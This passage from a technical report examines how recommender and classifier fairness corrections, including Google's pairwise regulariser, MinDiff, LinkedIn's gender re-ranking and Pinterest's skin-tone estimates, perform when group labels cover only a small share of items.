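Low coverage can also make a rule too lenient. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) replaces the lottery with random draws from the actual pool of candidates. For 20 members among 100 candidates, a 10% test at each place requires the first member by tenth place. If only one of the 20 has a label and the platform counts only that one, the same test doesn't require a member until ninetieth place. The platform would report that its lists comply even if most of the subgroup were at the bottom.

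For a group as small as Google's, proportional minimums would do little even if every item were labeled. When *p* is 0.2%, LinkedIn's rule requires no items from the group in the first 499 places, and the unadjusted lottery test requires none in the first 1,150. A rare group needs a bonus or a target set above its proportional share.

### New items, consent and incentives

Labels can be rarer among the candidates for a ranking than in the whole collection. Suppose annotators take a week to label an item, and 80% of the candidates in a news feed are less than a day old. If 5% of the older candidates have labels, only 1% of all candidates do. Survey labels avoid this delay when a known maker posts a new item, but not when the maker is new to the platform.

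Consent can rule out a correction whatever the coverage, as YouTube's promise to its creators does.

A live correction also changes people's reasons for answering. If members of the subgroup gain views by disclosing their membership, more of them may do so, which would make the correction work better. But outsiders would also gain views by claiming membership, and when the subgroup is tiny, even a low rate of false claims can outnumber the true ones. Suppose 2,000 of a million makers belong to the subgroup and 5% of them disclose it. If one in a thousand of the others makes a false claim, there are 100 true claims and about 1,000 false ones. These false claims would also make the audit less accurate, because it relies on the same answers. Geyik and colleagues leave it to future work to design a ranking that gives people no reason to misreport.

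### Ranking with probabilities

Some researchers reject the premise that nothing else identifies the other members. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, replace the missing labels with probabilities. Their method assumes that the platform knows the chance *P*ᵢ that each item *i* belongs to a group, and that the groups of different items are independent. It then looks for the most relevant ranking in which, for every *k*,

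Σ *P*ᵢ, over the first *k* items ≤ *U*ₖ · (1 + slackₖ),

where *U*ₖ is the largest number of places the group should hold. The left side is the expected number of members. The slack shrinks further down the list, because chance variation matters less in a longer list.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that, with high probability, the true count exceeds the limit by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/√*k*, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do much better, because the true count varies by chance, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If every item has a 50% chance of belonging to either of two groups, one group will hold at least eight of the top ten places about 11% of the time, however the platform orders the items. In the top 100, one group will hold at least 60 places only about 6% of the time.

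The omitted constants are large. For two groups with equal shares, a list of 25 items and a 5% chance of failure, the proved bound on a group's places in the top ten is more than 40 times the limit of five, so every ranking satisfies it. Mehrotra and Vishnoi set the slack by hand in their experiments, at less than a thousandth of the value in the theorem. The case for the method on short lists therefore depends on those experiments.

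Each experiment picked 25 items from 500. The fairness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means every group holds an equal number of places.

| Data | No correction | Ordinary corrections using the likeliest group | Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with more errors for the minority | 0.75 | At most 0.68 under strict fairness limits | 0.81 |
| Google image results for occupations | – | At most 0.77 | 0.81 |
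| Names of chess players, four groups by race and gender | Lower than all the corrections | About 0.61 | 0.67 |

In the synthetic data, 40% of the items that seemed to belong to the minority belonged to the majority, and the ordinary corrections, including LinkedIn's method, made the results less fair than no correction. Using probabilities of group membership avoided this while keeping at least 98% of the relevance. This approach also kept its advantage when the estimates were poor, as they were for chess players. Of the players to whom the name-based tools gave more than a 75% chance of being non-white men, only 31% were.

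None of these tests resembles a platform that has labels for 5% of its items and no information about group membership for the rest. Such a platform could give each unlabelled item the same 20% chance of membership. Any ten unlabelled items would then have two expected members, so every order would meet a 20% target, even one that puts all the unlabelled members last. The probabilities need to differ between items and be accurate for items at a given rank. If the ranker places members too low, an item in the top ten is less likely to be a member than the average across all ranks suggests.

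### Shuffling without any labels

*Fairness in Ranking* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) uses no group information and instead adds random noise to the order. The chance of drawing an order is proportional to e^(−θ*d*), where *d* is the number of pairs of items whose order differs from the original. A larger θ keeps the new order closer to the original. The platform can draw several orders and keep the best by some criterion, such as relevance.

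The researchers tested the effect of adding noise to rankings of ten people in two equal groups, and to lists of 10 to 100 people from a German credit dataset. In the smaller test, noise made very unfair orders much fairer and fair orders slightly less fair. The credit lists started out roughly fair by age and sex, and the researchers checked whether noise also made them fairer by housing status, which none of the methods had access to. They argue that noise can be a reasonable compromise between traits the platform knows about and traits it doesn't, but they offer no guarantee for any given group.

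Noise is a poor remedy for under-ranking. At θ = 1, one of the two settings in the credit test, neighbouring items swap places about 27% of the time. If every mixed pair consisted of neighbours, the accuracy for items outside the subgroup would fall from 67.8% to 58.2%, while the subgroup's would stay at 50%. The relative gap would shrink from 35.6% to about 16% with no benefit to the subgroup. Noise also moves items only about three places on average at most, even at θ = 0.5, so an item that the ranker wrongly put in eightieth place is still too low for users to see.

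### Classifiers that cover every item

A classifier can guess the group of every item, including newly posted ones. Guesses that are too inaccurate for an audit may still be good enough for a score bonus. The classifier from the previous section correctly flags 90% of a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of items, and wrongly flags 1% of the other items. If every flagged item gets a bonus, and the bonus removes the gap in mixed pairs where only the subgroup item receives it, the gap falls from 17.8 points to about 2.

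More than five outsiders get the bonus for every member who does, although they make up only 1% of the outsiders. The platform also still needs confirmed labels to choose the size of the bonus. If it treated all flagged items as members, it would underestimate the gap and set the bonus far too low. The calculation also assumes that the classifier misses members at random. If it misses the ones who least resemble the rest of the subgroup, those members will get no bonus, and they may be the ones the ranker treats worst.

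A minimum share works much worse with the same classifier. Only about 15% of the items the classifier flags belong to the group, so two flagged items in the top ten would include 0.3 group members on average.

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a live correction based on candidates' inferred gender. Its system counted how many candidates of each gender matched a search and re-ranked the results after each of its two scoring stages. In a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The typical share held by the less represented gender in the top 100 rose from about 77% of its target to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of its Recruiter product.

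This was an easier case than Google's because the groups were large and most searches presumably had plenty of candidates of each gender. The 95% also appears to count people by inferred gender, in which case it doesn't reflect errors in the inference. A representative list also doesn't prove that the scores are sound. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), which presents a re-ranking method for continuous traits such as age and income, warns that re-ranking based on a flawed score can give a misleading impression of fairness.

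Pinterest has worked at a larger scale, with billions of images. A model estimates the skin tone visible in each image, and the platform uses these estimates to show a wider variety of people in fashion and beauty results. Silva and colleagues measure success by the share of queries whose top results include every skin tone range, ignoring images with no visible skin. They first used simple re-ranking, then a determinantal point process, which selects items that are individually useful but unlike one another. They also changed retrieval, because a ranker cannot show a skin tone range that is missing from its candidates. Variety improved significantly in live use, and measures of usefulness stayed level or rose.

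Pinterest also uses the estimates in a filter that lets people narrow beauty searches to one of four skin tone ranges. According to Pinterest's *Introducing more inclusive beauty searches*, the company tested the filter on the web before extending it to mobile and to millions of searches. On a more recent, undated page, Pinterest still presents the filter as current. This suggests the skin tone model is still in use, but it isn't evidence that the automatic re-ranking from 2023 still runs.

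Pinterest's correction works because skin tone is visible in the image. The platform aims to show users a range of skin tones, so it doesn't need to determine the ethnicity of the person shown or of whoever posted the image. A video platform that wants to treat creators of different religions equally has no comparable signal.

### The cost of group thresholds

In Tomar's experiments, hiding labels changed an audit's recommendation less often than a plain rerun did, which might seem to suggest that missing labels hardly matter. The recommendation changed in 20.1% of comparisons with labels for 80% of people, and in 43.4% with labels for 10%. The figure exceeded the 53.8% for a rerun only when there were no labels, when it reached 60.2%. That was mostly because two of the five methods then produced exactly the same model as no correction, and an alphabetical rule broke the tie. Counting identical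 models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

These results provide little evidence about live corrections. They concern which method an audit recommends, and an audit can still recommend a correction that fails to reach most of a group. The experiments also involved no rankings.

His results on group thresholds are more relevant because they show how much a correction can reduce accuracy. Thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex together by 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. Part of that loss occurred because the method targets balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with positive and negative outcomes. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points. For the worst-off group, accuracy also fell by 13.3 points, and balanced accuracy fell by 3.2.

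Thresholds can only produce error rates that are achievable for every group, so results for the groups the model handles well have to worsen towards those for the group it handles worst. Tomar calls this "levelling down". When thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the uncorrected model in only 1.7% of cases. So even a platform with perfect labels would have reason to hesitate before using thresholds.

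### What a platform loses without re-ranking

A platform that cannot re-rank has to rely on scores alone, and Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that this has a drawback. A ranker scores each item separately, but the fairness of a list depends on which items appear together.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose all items are equally relevant, and the attention they get in places one to four is 1, 0.5, 0.39 and 0.33. Half of the queries return one item from group A and three from group B, and the other half return the reverse. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' average attention. A fixed score can only put all of group A first or all of group B first:

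| | One A item, three B items | Three A items, one B item | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores higher | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| B scores higher | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Re-rank each list | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Re-ranking does better because it can put the lone item in second place, whichever group it comes from. No fixed score can do this for both kinds of query. Unlimited training data wouldn't change this, and the researchers prove that random scores don't always solve the problem either.

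They also tested two practical ways of re-ranking. A greedy method fills one place at a time. It compares each group's best remaining item and picks the one that gives the list so far the better balance of relevance and fairness. Beam search keeps several partial lists, so a poor early choice matters less. On simulated lists of eight items, where the researchers could try every order, beam search with four partial lists came close to the best achievable balance, while a trained scoring model fell well short. On lists of ten defendants from the COMPAS data, re-ranking also did better overall, but the advantage shrank as relevance got more weight.

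Both methods require the group of every item, so the platforms that most need them can't use them. The loss is probably smaller for an audit like Google's. The proof concerns unfairness within each list, whereas pairwise accuracy averages over many queries, so a list that favours one group can offset a list that favours the other. Singh and colleagues show that scoring can fall short across queries too, but they acknowledge that their conclusions don't apply when fairness is defined as a property of the scores. A platform clearly gives up control over individual lists. Better scores may close an average gap, but the platform can't promise a recruiter that every page of results will be representative.

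### When a live correction is possible

Beutel and colleagues are right that Google could not base a live correction on its recorded labels. They do not report trying inferred labels, so their study doesn't show that every live correction was impossible. Whether inferred labels would have worked depends on how well a model could recognise the subgroup, which they do not identify.

How well a score bonus works depends on the share of the subgroup's items that the system can recognise, which can be very different from label coverage across all items. Suppose an online shop wants to support small businesses, which supply 0.2% of its products, and keeps a complete register of these businesses. It can give every eligible product a bonus even though it knows nothing about the owners of the other 99.8%. An employer ranking 200 applicants is in a similar position if nearly all of them state their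 gender on the application form and agree to this use of it.

A voluntary survey that reaches 5% of members offers no such route, unless the trait also shows in the items or in something else the platform may lawfully use. Before building anything, a platform can check this by taking a random sample of candidates from real queries, establishing their true groups, and counting how many of the subgroup's items the system would have recognised. If it would have recognised 10% of them, a bonus can close only about a tenth of the gap in percentage points, provided the ranker treats recognised and unrecognised members alike. If the subgroup makes up 0.2% of candidates, finding even 50 members means checking about 25,000 candidates.

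## How can training use a small labelled set?

A platform that cannot recognise most subgroup items when a query arrives may still be able to train its ranker to score them better. Engineers add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the ranker treats labelled subgroup items worse than other items. The penalty uses only labelled data, but training reduces it by changing weights that the ranker uses to score every item. Once training ends, the ranker needs no group labels.

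### How a few labels can change every score

Suppose a ranker has learned to take 0.6 points off any video in a minority language, and 80% of the subgroup's videos are in that language. The ranker often places these videos too low in the labelled pairs, so the training penalty reduces the deduction to 0.2. Every video in the language then gains 0.4 points, whether or not it is labelled.

The gain goes to videos in the minority language, which only roughly matches the subgroup. If 2,000 of a million videos belong to the subgroup and 1,600 of those are in the minority language, those 1,600 gain and the other 400 do not. If 1% of the remaining videos are also in that language, about 9,980 videos outside the subgroup gain too. A real ranker combines many features, so it can be more selective. The ordinary part of training also limits the side effects, because the model's predictions get worse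 if it raises videos that users don't want.

The improvement may not reach unlabelled items if the model can treat the labelled ones as special cases. Many rankers learn a separate set of numbers for each item. Such a model can reduce the penalty by raising the scores of a few hundred labelled videos without changing the language deduction.

Overfitting has a similar effect. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) examines a penalty of this kind in models large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Such a model makes no training errors, so the gap in training errors between groups is zero and so is the penalty, even if the model is unfair on new examples. Clicks are too noisy for a ranker to fit them all, but it could memorise a small labelled set that it trains on thousands of times.

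The labelled members may also differ from the unlabelled ones. If the makers who answered a survey mostly use the majority language, their videos provide little evidence of the deduction, and the penalty may not remove it.

A team can test for memorisation by hiding the labels of some known makers during training and then measuring accuracy on those makers' videos. This test does not show what happens to people who declined the survey, since the makers with hidden labels answered it. Google's results have the same limit, because an evaluation can only use subgroup items whose membership the platform knows.

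### The pairwise regulariser

Google's penalty, which Beutel and colleagues call pairwise regularisation, uses the random pairs from their experiment. For items *j* and *k* in a pair, let *y* be 1 for the clicked item and 0 for the other, and let *s* be 1 for a subgroup item and 0 for any other. Training minimises

Σ loss(prediction, outcome) + | Corr(*M*, *G*) |,

where

*M* = ( score(*j*) − score(*k*) ) · ( *y*ⱼ − *y*ₖ ),
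*G* = ( *s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ ) · ( *y*ⱼ − *y*ₖ ).

The sum is the ranker's ordinary loss over all its training data, most of which needs no group labels. The second term is a penalty equal to the absolute correlation between *M* and *G* over the experimental pairs. *M* is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's, so it is negative when the ranker gets the pair wrong. *G* is +1 if only the clicked item is in the subgroup, −1 if only the unclicked item is, and 0 if both items belong to the same group. The penalty is large when the ranker's margins are larger for one group's clicked items than for the other's.

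The paper mistakenly recommends that a team concerned with "intra-group" fairness keep only the pairs whose two group labels differ, which are the inter-group, or mixed, pairs. The formula works only for mixed pairs, because in same-group pairs *G* is always 0 and a correlation with a constant is undefined. A team that wanted to close a same-group gap would have to replace *G* with the group of the clicked item. The Google researchers applied the penalty to mixed pairs in their own experiment.

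The simplest way to remove the penalty is to raise every subgroup item's score by the same amount. Suppose the average margin in mixed pairs is 0.4 when the user clicked the subgroup item and 1.0 when the user clicked the other item. Adding 0.3 to every subgroup item's score makes both averages 0.7, so the correlation becomes zero. The model has no group labels to work from, so it can only approximate this increase through features that subgroup items tend to share.

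Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy. If the margin is always 1 when the user clicked a subgroup item, the ranker orders all those pairs correctly. If it is 4 in half of the other pairs and −2 in the rest, the average is also 1, but accuracy is 50%. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not provably achieve pairwise fairness. They chose it because it worked well in practice and was easy to use.

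A follow-up from Google, *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019), addresses this weakness for classifiers. It replaces the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole distributions:

ordinary loss + λ · MMD( predictions for group 0, predictions for group 1 ),

calculated only on examples with a negative outcome. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Google released the method as a tool called MinDiff. According to VentureBeat's *Google's MinDiff aims to mitigate unfair biases in classifiers* (2020), the company considers the MMD version better at both removing bias and preserving accuracy. The article also credits the correlation version with equalising the variance of the predictions, but a zero correlation with a two-valued group requires only equal averages.

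In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to pairs in a real recommender that combines several models, comparing the margins in the two kinds of mixed pair. Penalising any one model left a significant gap in pairwise accuracy, but penalising every model separately reduced it considerably. When a ranking formula combines predictions from several models, fixing one of them is therefore unlikely to be enough.

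### Why the pairs are rebalanced

Beutel and colleagues rebalanced the training pairs so that the clicked item belonged to the subgroup in about half of them. The only reason they give is that this provides enough data for a meaningful calculation, but the formula for a correlation also shows why the balance matters.

Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the user clicked a subgroup item, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average margins for those pairs and for the others. The covariance between the margin and the clicked item's group is *q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₂). The correlation divides this by the standard deviation of the margins, σ, and by that of the group, which is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). This leaves

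Corr = √( *q*(1 − *q*) ) · ( μ₁ − μ₂ ) / σ.

The same gap between the groups therefore produces a weaker penalty when *q* is far from one half. The table assumes a gap of half a standard deviation and batches of 1,000 pairs. A batch is the subset of the data used for one update of the model's weights.

| Share of pairs with the subgroup item clicked (*q*) | Correlation | Strength compared with an even split | Expected number of such pairs in a batch |
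|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 500 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 92% | 300 |
| 0.2% | 0.022 | 9% | 2 |

At 0.2%, the penalty is about 11 times weaker than at 50%. A batch of 1,000 pairs also has a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no pair in which the user clicked a subgroup item, and such a batch provides no comparison.

Engineers could multiply the weak penalty by 11, but that would also multiply its random error. Even with no gap between the groups, the correlation in a batch of 1,000 varies by about 0.03 by chance. This noise is larger than the signal of 0.022 when one group makes up 0.2% of the batch, whereas an even split gives a signal about eight times the noise.

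Using only mixed pairs removes most of this problem, because each pair contains a subgroup item. If users click that item 30% of the time, the penalty is only 8% weaker than with an even split. In Google's final setup, choosing mixed pairs probably mattered much more than balancing them.

Google's MinDiff tool balances the data differently. As TensorFlow's *Min Diff Data Preparation* explains, the engineer prepares one dataset from the sensitive group, one from the other group and a third of ordinary training data. Every training batch then contains some of each, so the penalty can always be calculated from both groups. The ordinary data need no group labels.

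Repeating scarce pairs to fill the batches makes training steadier but, as in an audit, adds no information about the subgroup. If a platform has 400 pairs in which users clicked a subgroup item and each batch has room for 500, the same pairs dominate every update and the model is more likely to memorise them. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* accordingly limits use to teams that have, or can get, enough labelled examples from the underperforming group.

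### What happened in Google's recommender

The test model differed from the production model only in the penalty. The table shows the relative advantage that items outside the subgroup had in pairwise accuracy.

| Pairs compared | Production model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Same-group pairs | 14.9% | 16.7% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted. The same-group gap widened slightly, which Beutel and colleagues describe as little change. A general bonus for the subgroup would have much the same effect, since it would not change how subgroup items rank against each other.

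Accuracy in mixed pairs fell for items outside the subgroup. The paper does not report by how much, but its ratios allow an estimate. Suppose that 0.2% of candidates belong to the subgroup and that accuracy in pairs with no subgroup item did not change. The invented accuracies that matched Google's original gaps then become:

| | Production model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs, user clicked the subgroup item | 64.0% | about 67.6% |
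| Mixed pairs, user clicked the other item | 86.8% | about 69.4% |
| Pairs with no subgroup item | 69.3% | 69.3% |

About five sixths of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy for the rest, and one sixth from higher accuracy for the subgroup. Under these two assumptions, the split is the same for any accuracies that fit the published ratios. The estimate also agrees with a finding that was not used to make it. After the change, accuracy for the rest was about the same in mixed pairs as in its same-group pairs. The team took this to mean that the model no longer exploited the difference between the groups.

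In most live experiments, the penalty had a neutral effect on overall engagement. This is reassuring for the platform, but overall engagement is a poor measure of how much accuracy was lost in the pairs that changed. If users click the subgroup item in 30% of mixed pairs, the estimated accuracy across mixed pairs falls from 80% to 69%. Those pairs are 0.4% of all pairs, so overall accuracy falls by about 0.04 percentage points. If the subgroup made up 30% of items, the same change would lower overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, which users might well notice.

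The penalty also made the ranker place subgroup items above others more often than users' average clicks justify. In the same example, the ranker puts the subgroup item first in 28% of mixed pairs before the change and 42% after, although users prefer it in only 30%. Beutel and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for reaching the users who do want subgroup items, and hope that more accurate models will reduce the excess. A critic could reply that some users now see items they want less.

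The results come from one test model, which the team picked at random from several because the live system and its data kept changing. A random choice avoids showing only the best model, but the paper does not report how much the others varied and gives no confidence intervals. The remaining gap of 2.6% could therefore be zero or considerably larger, and the rise in the same-group gap could be noise. The paper also does not include an ablation, a comparison with versions that leave out one part of the method, so it is unclear how well the penalty would have worked without rebalancing or with a tenth of the labelled pairs.

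### Two earlier studies at Google

Two earlier studies of classifiers include some of the missing comparisons. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how many labels adversarial training needs. They predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, a public collection of records in which 67% of the people are men.

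Their method adds an "adversary", a second part of the network that predicts a person's gender from the model's internal representation. Training improves the adversary's predictions but also changes the representation to make gender harder to predict. They trained the income predictor on all the data and the adversary on its own set of 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples with a known gender.

In most cases, 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to improve fairness significantly. Balancing men and women in this small set made the effect much stronger and more consistent over ten training runs, but reduced accuracy.

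The formula for the correlation penalty would not predict such a large benefit, because the penalty is only 6% weaker with 33% women than with an even split. Adversaries may be more sensitive to imbalance, since one that always guesses "man" is right 67% of the time without learning anything about the representation.

The choice of examples also determined which gap shrank. Training the adversary only on high earners mainly reduced the gap in how often the model recognised high earners, and training it only on low earners did the same for low earners. Google's later choice of mixed pairs for the ranking penalty follows the same logic.

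Collecting the 500 examples by random sampling takes far more than 500 labels when the group is rare. A balanced set of that size needs 250 members of the group, and finding them would take about 125,000 random labels if the group made up 0.2% of items.

The second study, *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, introduced the correlation penalty. Beutel and colleagues applied it to the classifier that detects product policy violations. For the few users who had shared their demographics, the team compared how often the classifier wrongly acted against each group's acceptable content. The table gives each group's error rate as a multiple of the rate for everyone else.

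| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Neural network with an adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | – |
| Neural network with a correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network with penalties for both groups | – | 1.11 |

The penalty worked about as well as the adversary and was more stable to train. These figures are better supported than those for the ranker because they are averages over ten training runs, with error bars.

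Switching to a neural network used no group labels, yet it narrowed Group 1's gap more than adding the penalty did afterwards. However, the switch raised error rates both for Group 2 and for the people outside it. A team with few labels should still try a better model before relying on a penalty.

A penalty for one group had little effect on another. The paper reports that Group 2's ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.31 when only Group 1 had a penalty, but elsewhere gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same starting model. If 1.25 is correct, Group 2's gap widened slightly. With penalties for both groups, Group 2's ratio fell to 1.11 but its error rate did not fall, so the ratio must have improved because the classifier made more errors on everyone else.

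### Later tests with partly labelled groups

Later research confirms that penalties can reduce gaps between groups, but gives less support to the idea that a small share of labels is enough. The studies below all concern classifiers, mostly for images, and none tests a group as small as 0.2%.

*Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) tested something close to Google's design. One of its baselines assigns every unlabelled image a random group, which the paper proves is equivalent to measuring the fairness gap only on the labelled images while the ordinary loss still uses all of them. As group labels became scarcer, down to 10% of one set of face photographs and 1% of another, accuracy held up but fairness worsened sharply.

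Ten percent of the first set is about 2,000 photographs, divided among four ethnic groups and three age classes, which leaves roughly 170 for each combination. The Adult study had only two groups, so its 500 balanced examples averaged 250 per group. The number of labelled examples per group may matter more than the percentage of the data that is labelled.

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Its method splits a model's internal representation into one part for prediction and another that absorbs information about the group. The researchers trained a model to predict whether people in photographs are attractive, and measured the gap between how often it classified women and men as attractive. Images without a gender label contributed only to the ordinary loss.

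| Images with a gender label | Gap, in percentage points | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.3 | 100% |
| 90% | 21.8 | 90% |
| 70% | 28.0 | 72% |
| 50% | 36.7 | 47% |
| 30% | 46.5 | 18% |
| No correction | 52.8 | 0% |

With 30% of labels, the method lost more than four fifths of its benefit, which is discouraging for a platform with only 5%. Part of the loss may come from the design of the test. Shkabrii and colleagues kept all settings fixed as they removed labels, so each batch contained fewer labelled images. Google's two studies with small labelled sets gave the penalty or the adversary a separate stream of labelled data, which keeps every batch full regardless of coverage. No one has yet compared the two arrangements with the same labels.

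### Filling in the missing groups

A team can guess the groups of unlabelled items rather than leave those items out of the penalty. Jung and colleagues train a separate classifier on the labelled images, accept its confident guesses and assign random groups to the rest. In most of their tests, this did better than accepting every guess or using only random groups. With 10% of the group labels, one version was 8.23 percentage points more accurate than a model trained only on the labelled images, and its gap between groups was 8.75 points smaller.

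Adding data without group labels also helped. With group labels for all the original photographs, a penalty reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups from 39 to 25 points. Adding 73,377 photographs without group labels reduced the gap to 24 points with no penalty. Combining the extra photographs with a penalty based on guessed groups reduced it to 19.5 points.

Kenfack (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, also recommends using only the most certain guesses. Across five datasets, applying a penalty to people whose group was uncertain could worsen the balance between fairness and accuracy. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, which uses a pairwise fairness measure, found that using an image model only to estimate how often the existing labels were wrong worked better than training directly on the groups it guessed.

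Two studies indicate how many label errors this kind of training can tolerate. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), accuracy for the worst-served group stayed high as long as fewer than 10% of the guessed labels were random. In the FairSplit experiment, the gap was 28.3 points when 10% of gender labels were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it was 53.1 points, no better than without correction.

A 10% limit is misleading for a rare group. The earlier classifier for a 0.2% subgroup is wrong about only 1% of all items, but most of the items it flags are outside the subgroup. A penalty based on its flags would therefore mostly compare items outside the subgroup with each other. A team should check the error rate among flagged items before training on them.

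*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) presents a method for building small synthetic training sets. It fills in missing group labels by clustering images by appearance and giving each cluster the most common group among its labelled images. Results worsened as labels fell from 75% to 5% of the data, but they remained less biased than those without a correction. This majority vote would probably assign a 0.2% subgroup's items to larger groups, unless those items looked similar enough to form their own clusters.

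In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) use no group labels. They infer hidden groups from patterns in the other features, then penalise correlation between the predictions and those groups. This reduced disparities on several standard datasets with a modest loss of accuracy. A platform with even a few labels should use them to check the inferred groups, because the strongest pattern among its videos may be a topic or format unrelated to the subgroup.

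### How far balance helps

Recent evidence on rebalancing is mixed, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) supports it. The researchers trained a model, then retrained only its final layer on held-out data, varying the ratio of minority to majority examples while keeping the total amount constant. Accuracy for the worst-served group closely followed the balance of the retraining data, so a small balanced set can help even when the main training data are imbalanced.

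Another FairSplit experiment suggests that some penalties can work without balanced data. When Shkabrii and colleagues reduced one gender to 5% of the training images, all of them labelled, their method still narrowed the gap from 54.0 to 18.2 points. A simpler penalty on the dependence between predictions and gender narrowed it to 19.4, but an adversarial method only to 52.3. This fits the Adult study, where the adversarial method worked much better with balanced data. At 5%, however, a batch of 128 images would still contain about six from the smaller group, while at 0.2% three batches in four would contain none.

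The theoretical guarantees are much weaker for rare groups. A model can give two groups equal average predictions in its training sample but not in the whole population. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) calculates how much data is enough to keep the population gap small. The amount grows with (1/*p*₀ + 1/*p*₁)², where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two groups' shares. This expression equals 16 for equal groups and about 251,000 when one group's share is 0.2%, so the guarantee requires almost 16,000 times as much data. Less may be enough in practice, but a small gap in the training pairs is weak evidence of a small gap elsewhere.

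Balance also does not help if the outcomes are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that having few examples of a disadvantaged group had no clear effect on fairness when the recorded outcomes were correct. When the outcomes were systematically wrong for that group, adding more of its examples could make the model less fair, and leaving the group out was sometimes better. Clicks that reflect users' prejudice pose the same risk for a recommender, and the penalty would not correct them because it treats only clicked items as wanted.
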